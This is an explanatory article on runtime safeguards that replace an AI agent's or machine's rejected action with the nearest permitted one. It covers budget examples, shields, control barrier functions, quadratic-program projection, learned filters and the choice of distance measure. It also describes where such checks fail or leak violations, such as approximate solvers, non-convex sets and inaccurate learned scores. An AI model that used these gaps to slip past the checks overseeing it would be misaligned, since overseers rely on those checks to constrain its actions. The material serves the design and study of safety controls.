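# Repairing unsafe AI decisions by substituting the nearest permitted action: methods, failures and measurement

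## What it means to repair a rejected AI decision

AI systems that steer vehicles, and language-model agents that operate software tools, often act through a safeguard. This is a program that checks each action against written rules, such as a speed limit or a spending limit, before the action takes effect. When an action breaks a rule, the safeguard can refuse it. Some safeguards instead repair the action by replacing it with the closest permitted one. Control engineers developed this kind of repair for machines such as aircraft and robots, and researchers have begun to apply it to language-model agents.

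Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 units has already spent 60 and proposes to spend 70 more. The total would be 130, which breaks the budget rule. The largest payment the rule permits is 40, which is also the permitted amount nearest to 70, so a safeguard that repairs decisions would pay 40. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a checking system for tool calls, gives this example and applies the repair only when the task allows a smaller amount.

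### The three-branch rule

The 70-unit payment is the *proposal*, the action the AI puts forward before any check. The *admissible set* contains all actions that the written rules permit in the current situation, here every payment from 0 to 40 units. Before the agent had spent anything, the set included payments up to 100 units. The *checker* is the program that decides whether an action is in the set. *Distance* is the chosen measure of how much two actions differ. For payments, the obvious choice is the difference between the amounts, so a payment of 40 is 30 units from the proposal and a payment of 10 is 60 units from it. *Minimal repair*, also called projection, replaces a rejected proposal with the closest admissible action. The *drift* is the distance between the proposal and the action carried out, here 30 units.

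*Blocking* a rejected proposal means refusing it without substituting another version. The agent may try again, perhaps guided by a message explaining the refusal, but the checker evaluates its next attempt as a new proposal.

A *fallback* is a fixed conservative action, such as stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected an impending ground collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot was no longer flying the aircraft, so staying close to the pilot's input had no value and a fixed recovery manoeuvre was the sensible response.

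Miller (2026), in *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, puts approval, repair and fallback together in one rule. Write *s* for the current situation, *d* for the proposal, *A*(*s*) for the admissible set, Δ(*a*, *d*) for the distance between an action *a* and the proposal, and *f*(*s*) for the fallback. The action that runs, *G*(*d*, *s*), depends on which of three conditions holds:

| Condition | *G*(*d*, *s*) | With 60 of 100 units spent |
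| --- | --- | --- |
| *d* ∈ *A*(*s*) | *d* | A proposal of 25 runs as 25 |
| *d* ∉ *A*(*s*) and *A*(*s*) ≠ ∅ | argmin of Δ(*a*, *d*) over all *a* ∈ *A*(*s*) | A proposal of 70 runs as 40 |
| *A*(*s*) = ∅ | *f*(*s*) | If the shop also demands at least 50 per payment, no payment fits, and the agent stops |

The system runs the proposed action if it is admissible. Otherwise, it runs the admissible action closest to the proposal ("argmin" means the action at which the distance is smallest). If no action is admissible, it runs the fallback. The budget rule alone never triggers the fallback, because a payment of zero always satisfies that rule. The fallback is needed only when rules conflict, as the budget rule can with the shop's minimum.

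A proposal may be a route or a list of waypoints that a machine cannot execute directly. In that case, Miller first translates it into an action and measures the distance from that action. If two admissible actions are equally close to the proposal, the designer has to supply a stable way of choosing between them. Miller also uses the fallback in situations the notation does not show, where admissible actions may exist but the computation fails because rules conflict, estimates of the situation are uncertain or safety margins are tight.

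### What the two usual guarantees leave open

Designers usually want a repair to have two properties. Its output should always be admissible: *G*(*d*, *s*) ∈ *A*(*s*) for every proposal *d*. It should also leave admissible proposals unchanged: *G*(*d*, *s*) = *d* whenever *d* ∈ *A*(*s*). In *Edit Automata*, a study of security monitors for computer programs, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) call the first property soundness and the second transparency. Their transparency is a little looser than the formula, since it lets a monitor alter a valid run as long as the meaning stays the same, for example by closing a file once instead of twice.

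The three-branch rule meets the first property only when *A*(*s*) contains at least one action, because the fallback cannot belong to an empty set. For example, if every option open to a car breaks some rule, stopping breaks one too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by requiring the same two properties of a perfect safety filter only within the *safe set*, the situations from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe indefinitely. A suitable action always exists inside that set. The first property can also fail when the rule is implemented in software. Miller, who also tried the three-branch rule in simulation, concedes that approximate solvers and non-convex admissible sets (roughly, sets with gaps or dents) can result in some executed actions that break the rules.

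Even when both properties hold perfectly, they leave the treatment of bad proposals almost entirely open. Suppose an agent may pay at most 40. When it proposes more, one safeguard pays 40, another pays nothing, and a third pays one unit. All three produce only admissible payments and leave a proposal of 25 unchanged, but only the first performs a minimal repair. Ligatti and colleagues noted that a monitor that only has to be sound could output the same fixed stream of actions whatever the program does, and so enforce any property, "but often not in a useful manner". Transparency rules this out only when the input is good.

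*Predictability of Enforcement* (Bielova and Massacci, 2011) made the same complaint after an industrial case study in e-health, and proposed a further property called predictability, or "no surprises on bad input". It is modelled on continuity in calculus, where a small change in the input does not make the output jump. The budget example shows why this is appealing. When a proposal rises from 40 to 41, the payment stays at 40 under the safeguard that pays 40, but falls from 40 to zero under the one that pays nothing.

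So minimal repair is better behaved than the two properties require, but it takes no account of what the user is trying to do. Suppose the 70 units were for a train ticket. A payment of 40 buys no ticket, and if the seller keeps it as a deposit, the user would have been better off had the payment been blocked. If the 70 units were instead a top-up for a prepaid phone, a payment of 40 would give the user most of the credit they wanted. The budget, the amount already spent, the proposal and the repair are identical in the two cases, so nothing in *A*(*s*) or Δ can distinguish them. Only the task differs, which is why Sankar and colleagues treat preserving the user's intent as a separate condition alongside admissibility.

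The two properties do not rule out harm either. A *violation* is an executed action that breaks a written rule; *harm* is actual damage, whether or not a rule was broken. If the payee is a fraudster, a repaired payment of 40 units is admissible but still harmful. If the original proposal is to send the fraudster 25 units, transparency even requires the safeguard to let it through unchanged. Adding a rule about payees would fix that case, but the guarantee would then cover only amounts and payees. Sankar and colleagues accept this limit for their own system, whose guarantee is relative to the written policy. The system's proofs do not catch errors or omissions made in translating a natural-language policy into formal rules.

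### How the idea developed

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, such as a rule against sending messages after reading a file. In a footnote, Schneider treats substituting an acceptable step as "not materially different" from termination. That is fair for Schneider's question, which was what rules a monitor can enforce at all, but the difference is large for someone who needs the program to finish its work. Ligatti and colleagues developed a theory of substitution in which the monitor edits the program's stream of actions. It can suppress a single action or insert new ones, as well as halt the program.

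Hardware such as a traffic-light controller must produce an output at every moment, so a monitor can neither halt it nor hold back its output while waiting for more information. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed automatically constructing a *shield* from a few formal rules. The shield corrects the controller's output in the same instant, only when necessary and as little as possible. The researchers reasoned that a small correction is more likely to preserve the many behaviours that the safety rules do not mention, such as timing for traffic flow. If the controller turns both roads green, the rules permit turning either light or both red, and turning only one red is the smaller correction.

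Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues then applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects the choice afterwards. It uses a coarse model of the environment to look ahead, since a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. They kept the phrase "minimum interference" but defined it by how little the shield forbids, rather than by how close a substitute is to the rejected choice.

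Control engineers call a similar arrangement *run time assurance* or a *safety filter*. A safety filter checks every proposal and changes those it judges unsafe. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter receives the machine's state and the desired input, and returns an actual input that aims to keep the machine safe and, so far as safety allows, stay as close as possible to the desired input. This field added a definition of safety in terms of motion. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is already outside the safe set, because braking can't prevent a crash. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the various filters in one framework and traces a modular structure shared by methods that look quite different. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which engineers compute on a simplified model with finitely many states, from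 filters, which are defined directly on the original system, whose states are often continuous.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed extending safety filters to dialogue with language models. In its example, the filter amends an assistant's utterance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The guardrails that followed for tool-using agents mostly focused on deciding which actions to allow. Sankar and colleagues survey several of them. CaMeL (2025) separates trusted control flow from untrusted data. Progent (2026) expresses least-privilege policies, which grant an agent only the access it needs, as symbolic constraints on tool calls. AgentSpec (2026) gives developers a language for specifying triggers, conditions and enforcement actions. ToolSafe (2026) sends the agent feedback to use in its later reasoning. Miller's 2026 work includes a log of each proposal, the rule evaluations, the branch taken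 and the executed action, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. Sankar and colleagues added a search for an edit to the agent's own call that preserves the user's intent and comes with a machine-checked proof that the rules allow it.

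## Computing the nearest permitted action

How hard it is to find the nearest permitted action depends mostly on the shape of the permitted set. If the rules give a single range, one comparison is enough. If they are linear, a computer can solve a small case exactly in under a millisecond. If the set has gaps, or if designers need a trained neural network to identify safe actions, they usually use an approximation and lose part of the guarantee.

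### Clipping, and one linear rule

When the rules set only a lowest value *l* and a highest value *u*, the nearest permitted action to a proposed action *d* is min(max(*d*, *l*), *u*). Engineers call this clipping or saturation. For example, if payments must be between 0 and 40, a proposed payment of 70 becomes 40. If an action has several components, each with its own range, the safeguard can clip each one separately. This gives the nearest permitted action by straight-line distance, because the square of that distance is the sum of the squared changes to the components, and clipping makes each change as small as possible.

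Clipping doesn't work when a rule limits several components jointly. Suppose an agent proposes to pay 3 units to one supplier and 1 unit to another, and the two payments together may not exceed 2. Neither payment breaks a limit of its own, so clipping leaves both unchanged and the total stays at 4.

Write the proposal as *d* = (3, 1) and the rule as *w*·*a* ≤ *b*, with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = 2. (The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results, so *w*·*a* is just *x* + *y*.) The admissible actions lie on one side of a straight line, and *w* points directly across that line toward the forbidden side. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the repair must have the form *d* − λ*w* for some number λ. Choosing λ so that the rule only just holds gives *w*·(*d* − λ*w*) = *b*, and therefore λ = (*w*·*d* − *b*)/(*w*·*w*). If the proposal already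 satisfies the rule, this number is zero or negative and no correction is necessary. The whole repair is then

*G*(*d*) = *d* − max(0, (*w*·*d* − *b*)/(*w*·*w*)) *w*

For the two suppliers, *w*·*d* = 4, which is 2 over the limit, and *w*·*w* = 2. So λ = 1 and the repair is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), with a drift of about 1.41. Cutting only the larger payment, to (1, 1), would give a drift of 2, and scaling both payments proportionally, to (1.5, 0.5), would give about 1.58. The formula subtracts the same amount from each payment, which here reduces the smaller one to zero. Different units or weights in the distance would divide the cut differently.

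To use the formula, a designer needs *w* and *b*. These are easy to find for a budget, but a limit on a machine usually applies to a consequence of the action, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learned the missing numbers from data. For each measured quantity, they trained a small neural network to estimate how strongly each component of the action would change that quantity by the next time step. A limit on the quantity then becomes the linear rule that its current value plus *g*·*a* must not exceed the limit, where *g* is the network's output. The safety layer applies the closed formula above, which took three lines of code.

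When there were several limits, the layer computed λ for each and applied only the largest correction, which is exact only if at most one limit is binding at the solution. Dalal and colleagues argued that this is reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is the closest at any moment. In four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay clear of walls, the layer prevented every violation during training across ten random seeds, while penalising the agent for going near the walls did not. In the ball tasks, the layer had a margin for error because it began correcting a tenth of the way in from each wall.

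The linear model did less well on harder tasks. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the same layer on a simulated robot arm that had to catch a ball. Adding the layer lowered the success rate from 100% to 70% with one controller and from 97% to 60% with another. Wang and colleagues argue that a linear model poorly describes an arm with many joints and strongly nonlinear motion. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is plausible.

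### Several rules at once

Now suppose the smaller supplier must receive at least 1 unit. The proposal (3, 1) breaks only the limit on the total. Repairing the total gives (2, 0), which breaks the minimum. Repairing the minimum gives (2, 1), which breaks the limit on the total again. A second round gives (1.5, 0.5) and then (1.5, 1). Each round halves the excess but never removes it. The nearest payment that satisfies both rules is (1, 1), which takes the entire cut from the larger supplier. The rounds approach this answer here, but with other rules they can settle on a permitted action that is not the nearest.

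The safeguard therefore has to consider all the rules together. It finds the action *a* that minimises ½‖*a* − *d*‖², half the squared distance between *a* and *d*, subject to *w*ᵢ·*a* ≤ *b*ᵢ for every rule *i*. This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear rules, and standard software solves it.

A candidate is the nearest permitted action if and only if it is permitted and equals the proposal minus a sum of terms λᵢ*w*ᵢ, where no λᵢ is negative and λᵢ is positive only for rules that the candidate meets with equality. To test (1, 1), write the minimum as −*y* ≤ −1, so that its *w* is (0, −1). The proposal minus the candidate is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), which equals 2 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, −1). Both λᵢ are positive, so (1, 1) is the nearest permitted action.

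The test also catches a subtler mistake, which is to make every broken rule hold exactly. If we replace the minimum with a cap of 2 on the larger supplier's payment and the agent proposes (3, 2), the proposal breaks both the cap and the limit on the total. Making both hold exactly gives (2, 0), which is admissible and has a drift of 2.24. But the push for the cap is −1, and the negative sign means that fixing the larger supplier's payment at the cap makes it too high. Repairing the total alone gives (1.5, 0.5), which also respects the cap and has a drift of only 2.12.

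Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, uses this test to avoid calling a general solver. The method first makes all the broken rules hold exactly and checks the result. If the check fails, it tries other combinations of rules until one passes. An action with two components never needs more than two rules to determine the answer, so ten rules give at most 56 combinations. In a simulation with two obstacles, the method took 17 microseconds per step on average, compared with 658 for a standard solver, and the answers agreed to within a ten-millionth. A machine with a fixed deadline has to plan for the slowest step, which improved less, from 20 milliseconds to 3.8.

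Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues noticed in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) that the binding rules usually stay the same from one moment to the next. Their filter reuses the previous combination of binding rules as long as it passes the test. In an aircraft simulation, it had to search for a new combination at only 8 of 3,000 time steps. They avoided solvers because certifying one for every possible flight condition is difficult, and a solver may not finish before the next update is due.

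A faster solver does not help if the rules contradict each other. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that a quadratic program can have no solution when the safety rules require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. They give ways to check for such conflicts in advance in some linear systems, and show that, with a suitable choice of distance, the exact repair in those systems reduces to clipping. A common alternative, which Mestres and colleagues used in the aircraft simulation, is to penalize rule violations instead of forbidding them. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may break a rule.

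### From a danger zone to a linear rule

Robot safety rules are usually about where the machine may be, whereas the repair needs a rule about what it may do now. A *control barrier function* provides the conversion. The designer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative in the danger zone. The rule then limits how fast *h* may fall:

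rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive number that the designer sets. If *h* is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres away may approach at up to 5 metres per second, one 1 metre away at up to 0.5 metres per second, and one touching the wall not at all. Because the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance, *h* can fall no faster than *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero. A larger α lets the robot get closer before the filter steps in.

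The rule is linear in the action for a large class of machines, which engineers call control-affine. The state *x* of such a machine changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action. The first term does not depend on the action, and the second is proportional to it. The rate of change of *h* is then ∇*h*·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*·*g*(*x*)*u*, where ∇*h* points in the direction in which *h* rises fastest. At any given moment, everything in this expression except *u* is fixed, however curved the danger zone is.

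For example, suppose a round pillar of radius 1 stands at the origin and a robot at (−2, 0) sets its velocity (*u*ₓ, *u*ᵧ) directly. With *h* = *x*² + *y*² − 1, *h* is 3 at the robot's position and its rate of change is −4*u*ₓ. If α = 1, the rule becomes −4*u*ₓ ≥ −3, or *u*ₓ ≤ 0.75. The filter therefore changes a proposed velocity of (2, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.5), reducing the speed toward the pillar and leaving the sideways speed unchanged.

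Many machines control acceleration instead of velocity. Acceleration does not immediately affect the rate of change of *h*, so the rule as written would not constrain the action. Goel's simulation therefore also uses the second derivative and requires *h*″ + 4*h*′ + 4*h* ≥ 0, which is again linear in the action.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues combined these rules with performance goals in a single quadratic program, with cars in mind. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that if the machine starts in the safe region, the filter keeps it there at all later times.

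The guarantee holds only if, at every state, some action available to the machine satisfies the rule. If *h* is the distance to a wall, a robot that can change its velocity instantly always has such an action, but a car may be moving too fast to brake in time, so its *h* must depend on speed as well as position. The equations of motion must also be correct. Mestres and colleagues note that, because a computer holds each action fixed until its next update, a machine can break the rule between updates unless the designer makes the rule stricter.

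### Why convex sets behave well

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and closed if it includes its edge. Ranges and combinations of linear rules written with ≤ have both properties. A designer can use these properties to answer most questions about minimal repair.

Closedness ensures that a nearest action exists. If the budget rule required payments to be less than 40 instead of at most 40, a payment of 39.9 would be closer to 70 than 39 is, 39.99 would be closer still, and no permitted payment would be the closest.

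If the set of permitted actions is convex, only one of them is nearest to the proposal. Suppose two permitted actions were both 5 units from the proposal and 6 units from each other. Their midpoint would also be permitted, and by Pythagoras it would be only 4 units from the proposal, so neither of the two would be nearest. The same argument works for any two equally distant actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume a convex set so that each proposal has exactly one repair. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly replace a complicated safe set with a simpler convex one that fits inside it. This replacement rules out any safe action outside the simpler set.

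Convexity also means that repair never magnifies differences. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the repairs of proposals *d*₁ and *d*₂, then ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖ ≤ ‖*d*₁ − *d*₂‖. The proof starts from an angle. Seen from the repair *p*₁, the direction back to *d*₁ and the direction to any other admissible action *a* are at least a right angle apart, so (*d*₁ − *p*₁)·(*a* − *p*₁) ≤ 0. If the angle were smaller, a short step from *p*₁ toward *a* would stay inside the set and get closer to *d*₁. Using *p*₂ as the other action, writing the same inequality with the two proposals swapped, and adding the results gives

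‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖² ≤ (*d*₁ − *d*₂)·(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The right-hand side is at most ‖*d*₁ − *d*₂‖ × ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖, and dividing by ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖ finishes the proof.

When only the limit on the total applies, the proposals (3, 1) and (3, 2) are 1 unit apart, and their repairs (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) are 0.71 apart. This is a strong form of the "no surprises on bad input" property that Bielova and Massacci wanted. Different proposals can also have the same repair, as (3, 1) and (4, 2) do, which causes trouble for an AI that learns from gradients passed through the projection.

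Both results depend on straight-line distance. If distance meant the sum of the changes to the two payments, (2, 0) and (1, 1) would tie as repairs of (3, 1). The inequality compares only proposals made in the same situation. When the machine moves, the admissible set changes too, and the repair could in principle jump. Mestres and colleagues show that the repair doesn't jump if the functions involved are smooth, an answer always exists and the binding rules constrain the action in independent directions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) had earlier given conditions of this kind for a quadratic program that combines safety with a control goal.

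### Sets with gaps

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle that blocks the middle of the road, from 1 metre left of centre to 1 metre right of it. The action is the car's sideways position as it passes, with left negative. The admissible set has two pieces, −1 or less and +1 or more. (The edges of the road add outer limits that don't matter here.)

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and the nearest permitted sideways offsets are −1 and +1 metres. A proposed offset of 0 is equally far from both. A fixed preference, such as always passing on the right, breaks the tie, but the repaired offset still jumps at 0. A proposal of −0.01 becomes −1 and a proposal of +0.01 becomes +1, so a 2-centimetre difference in the proposal changes the car's position by 2 metres. If sensor noise makes the proposals fluctuate around 0, the car will swerve from side to side. Averaging the two repairs would be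 worse, because it would send the car straight into the obstacle.

Each piece is convex, so the safeguard can find the nearest action in each and take the closer of the two. This method gives the exact answer, but ten obstacles, each with two ways round, can produce 1,024 pieces to check. A designer can instead commit the car to one side until it has passed the obstacle. That removes the jump and keeps the computation easy, though the chosen side will sometimes be the farther one.

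The pillar example avoids the problem differently. There are two ways round the pillar, but at each instant the control barrier function imposes a single linear rule on the velocity, so every proposal has one repair and there is no side to choose. A robot that keeps proposing to drive straight at the pillar will slow down and stall in front of it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such undesired resting points.

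### Approximate repairs

The methods described so far need rules written as equations. A robot arm working from camera images, or a humanoid with dozens of joints, may have no usable equations, so a learned score must replace the checker. The set of actions with acceptable scores can have any shape. Designers may also want a faster method even when an exact filter exists. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a learned approximation of its quadratic program for use when computing time is short, but the formal guarantees apply only to the exact version.

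**Sampling.** The simplest method generates many candidate actions, scores them all and runs the one closest to the proposed action that passes the safety check. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai used this method on a simulated robot arm with instructions such as "avoid the milk box". A neural network estimated the worst safety level that would follow each action. When the proposed action failed, the filter created 100 candidates by adding random noise to it and, in block-stacking tasks, drew another 100 from a policy trained purely for safety. If no candidate passed, the filter used that safety policy's average action.

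The table gives results over 50 scenes for two tasks, moving a block and wiping a table. Success means the arm completed the task, even if it hit something on the way.

| | Moving: collisions | Moving: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Filter with exact object positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 8.6% |
| Filter with camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6.4% |

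These are weak results for a safety filter. Collisions remained common even when the filter was given the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't fully explain them. Tabbara and colleagues observed that the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle, and that when two obstacles stood close together, it sometimes avoided one by hitting the other.

Sampling isn't guaranteed to find the nearest admissible action, and the closest candidate in the sample may be far from it. Adding candidates narrows this gap only slowly. In the seven-dimensional action space of the block-moving task, a grid with just ten values per dimension would have ten million points. Sampling can also miss the admissible set entirely. If 1% of the sampled region is admissible, 100 random candidates all miss it about 37% of the time. An action that passes the check may still be unsafe if the learned score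 is inaccurate.

Selecting from 200 candidates took about 220 milliseconds per step, but the arm needed a command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator waited for each command, which a physical arm could not do. Running the safety policy's own action, without searching for a nearby one, took 43 milliseconds. The two methods had similar collision rates on most tasks, but skipping the search reduced success from 52% to 33% when the arm had to stack three blocks using camera images. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training a network to output the nearest safe action directly.

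**Training a network to output the repair.** *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes the state and the proposal and returns a correction, so a repair needs only one pass through the network. Training minimises the squared drift plus a penalty weight λ times the amount by which a learned harm score exceeds its limit.

In the budget example, the penalty weight λ determines whthe network's answer stays within the limit. For a proposal of 70 and a limit of 40, the network would minimise (70 − *a*)² + λ × (the excess of *a* over 40). With λ = 20, the best answer is 60, which breaks the limit. The answer falls to 40 only when λ reaches 60, and a proposal of 140 would need a λ of 200. The weight also mattered greatly in a simple braking task, where Zhang and colleagues' filter kept every run safe at the full weight and 99.99% of runs at half of it, but almost none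 at a quarter.

When every available action has a harm score above the limit, the penalty steers the network toward the least harmful one, so *FAITH* has no separate fallback. In one test, Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated 29-joint humanoid standing near a protected area. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area when the push was too strong. The filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.5% to 85.5%, slightly above the 84.5% of the best conventional barrier filter, although its task reward was about 30% lower. In a walking test, 99.95% of runs were safe, up from 80.4% with no filter, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. Zhang and colleagues trained the walking policy together with the filter, so the walking results are not due to the filter alone.

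They also compared the network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, using the same safety score. The search was 18 times slower. It did equally well in the braking task but slightly worse in a driving task, where 96.9% of runs were safe compared with 100% for the network.

Zhang and colleagues state that the trained controller has no formal guarantee of safety or optimality. Both of the usual properties of a repair therefore depend on how well the network is trained. It may return an inadmissible action, and it may alter an admissible proposal because nothing forces its correction to be exactly zero.

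**Aiming at a safety score.** *MORTAR* repairs actions but does not perform minimal repair, because its objective does not include distance from the proposal. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict a score for how well the rest of a run would satisfy the specification, with negative scores meaning failure. If a proposal's predicted score is below zero, the method looks for an action whose score is close to a target, set at two standard deviations above the average score in the training data. The repair tends to stay fairly close to the proposal only because the search starts there, takes at most three steps and stops as soon as the score is acceptable.

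The algorithm also gives only weak assurance that its output is permitted. The predictor classified between 83% and 94% of test cases correctly. After the search stops, the algorithm rescales the change and clips the result without scoring it again, so the action that runs may not be the one that passed.

The method is fast, however, adding an average of 1.3 milliseconds per step. A conventional search with up to 100 iterations took 28 milliseconds in total, which is too slow for a controller that runs 60 times a second. The improvements in success rate were mostly small. Success at putting a peg into a hole rose from 82% to 86% with one controller and from 92% to 98% with another. Wang and colleagues write that *MORTAR* had the best success rate on every task under the standard specifications. But in their main comparison, success at ball balancing fell from 100% to 93% with one controller,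 while another of their tables gives 100% for the same case.

**Learning the rule and projecting exactly.** *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) returns to an approach closer to Dalal's. A network outputs one linear rule for each state, and the filter finds the exact nearest action that satisfies it. The set of permitted actions is convex by construction, so the repair is unique and similar proposals in the same state get similar repairs. All the error is in the learned rule, which is only as reliable as the model of the machine behind it. In two simulated control tasks, the method had about a hundredth as many failures during training as established alternatives. Every learned rule permits at least one action by design, so the filter always returns an action, even in a state where none is safe.

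## Choosing the measure of distance

A safeguard can't find the nearest permitted action until someone has decided how to measure distance, and that decision can determine which action runs.

Suppose an agent proposes to pay 900 euros today, but payments over 500 euros must wait two days. The safeguard rejects the proposal and considers two replacements, paying 500 euros today or paying 900 euros in two days. If it measures straight-line distance in euros and days, the smaller payment is 400 units from the proposal and the later payment is 2, so the agent pays 900 euros in two days. If the programmer instead stored amounts in thousands of euros and times in hours, the smaller payment is 0.4 units away and the later one is 48, so the agent pays 500 euros today, even though the rule, the proposal and the distance formula are the same.

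### Units and weights

In this example, every permitted payment either cuts the amount by at least 400 euros or waits at least two days, so the safeguard only has to compare a cut of 400 euros with a delay of two days. If one day of delay counts as much as *r* euros, the later payment is 2*r* euros away, so it is nearer than the reduced payment whenever *r* is below 200.

The same rate, *r*, decides what happens to every other proposal above 500 euros. The safeguard cuts those of up to 500 + 2*r* euros to 500 euros and postpones larger ones. Measuring in euros and days sets *r* to 1, so the safeguard postpones everything above 502 euros. Measuring in thousands of euros and hours sets *r* to 24,000, so the safeguard would cut a payment of 48,000 euros to 500 euros today rather than delay it. Nobody would choose either rate on purpose. Even with a sensible rate, the outcome changes abruptly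 at the threshold, because the permitted set is not convex. With *r* at 200, a proposal of 899 euros becomes 500 euros today, and a proposal of 901 euros goes out in full two days later.

A common remedy is to divide each component by its usual range, which makes the units irrelevant. But the answer then depends on the ranges:

| How the safeguard measures | Distance to 500 euros today | Distance to 900 euros in two days | What runs |
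| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euros and days | 400 | 2 | 900 euros in two days |
| Thousands of euros and hours | 0.4 | 48 | 500 euros today |
| Shares of 1,000 euros and of 30 days | 0.4 | 0.07 | 900 euros in two days |
| Shares of 1,000 euros and of 4 days | 0.4 | 0.5 | 500 euros today |

The longest delay the system allows is a poor measure of how much two days matter to the person paying. Asking that person what a day of delay is worth is probably better.

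A weighted distance makes such judgements explicit by giving each component *i* a weight *q*ᵢ and adding up *q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)² over the components. For a single linear rule *w*·*a* ≤ *b*, the repair then lowers component *i* by λ*w*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, where λ is the excess *w*·*d* − *b* divided by the sum of *w*ⱼ²/*q*ⱼ over all components *j*. Raising a component's weight therefore reduces how much the repair changes it.

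In the earlier example, two suppliers were to receive 3 units and 1 unit, but the total may not exceed 2. The nearest permitted payments depend on how the distance weights each supplier. Equal weights give (2, 0), which leaves the smaller supplier with nothing. Giving the smaller supplier a weight of 3 yields (1.5, 0.5), the same as scaling both payments down in proportion. As that weight grows, the repair approaches (1, 1), and the larger supplier bears the whole cut.

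### Fields and sequences of actions

Many parts of an action, such as account numbers, have no meaningful scale. For these parts, a designer can count how many fields the repair changes, which is called the Hamming distance. In the traffic-light shield described earlier, turning one light red changes one output, a distance of one, and turning both red changes two.

In the payment example, counting changed fields gives a tie, because one replacement changes only the amount and the other only the date. Paying 1 euro today ties with them too, since it also changes one field. A designer who counts fields needs another measure to break ties, and probably also weights, because changing a payment's recipient is usually more serious than changing its reference line.

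For a sequence of actions, the usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives an example in which ties are again a problem. A policy forbids a program to send data over the network after reading a secret file, unless it first logs the send. The program reads the file and then tries to send data without logging it. A monitor could insert the log entry, delete the read or delete the send, each in one edit. But inserting the log entry still lets the data leave the machine, while deleting the send prevents this.

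Researchers in program security had argued about this problem before anyone applied it to AI agents. Ligatti and colleagues had drawn a monitor by hand for a market in which anyone who takes some apples must pay for the same number. They had also proved a theorem with a recipe for building a monitor for any such policy. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried, as an exercise, to use the theorem to show that the hand-drawn monitor was correct. They failed, and the recipe produced a different monitor.

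Both monitors are sound and transparent, and they treat an honest customer equivalently. They differ when a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, and then takes and pays for two more. The hand-drawn monitor replaces the unpaid apple with a warning and lets the later purchase through. The monitor built from the theorem outputs nothing, because it releases only the longest valid beginning of the sequence, and here even the first action was invalid.

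Bielova and Massacci argue that neither soundness nor transparency connects a bad input to any particular good output, so a proof of both can't show that the monitor fixes bad behaviour as its designer wanted. They write that for the theorem's monitor, "the only available theoretical fix is amputation". In a hospital, amputation could mean that one doctor's failure to enter a protocol number stops every later request for drugs, including other doctors' requests.

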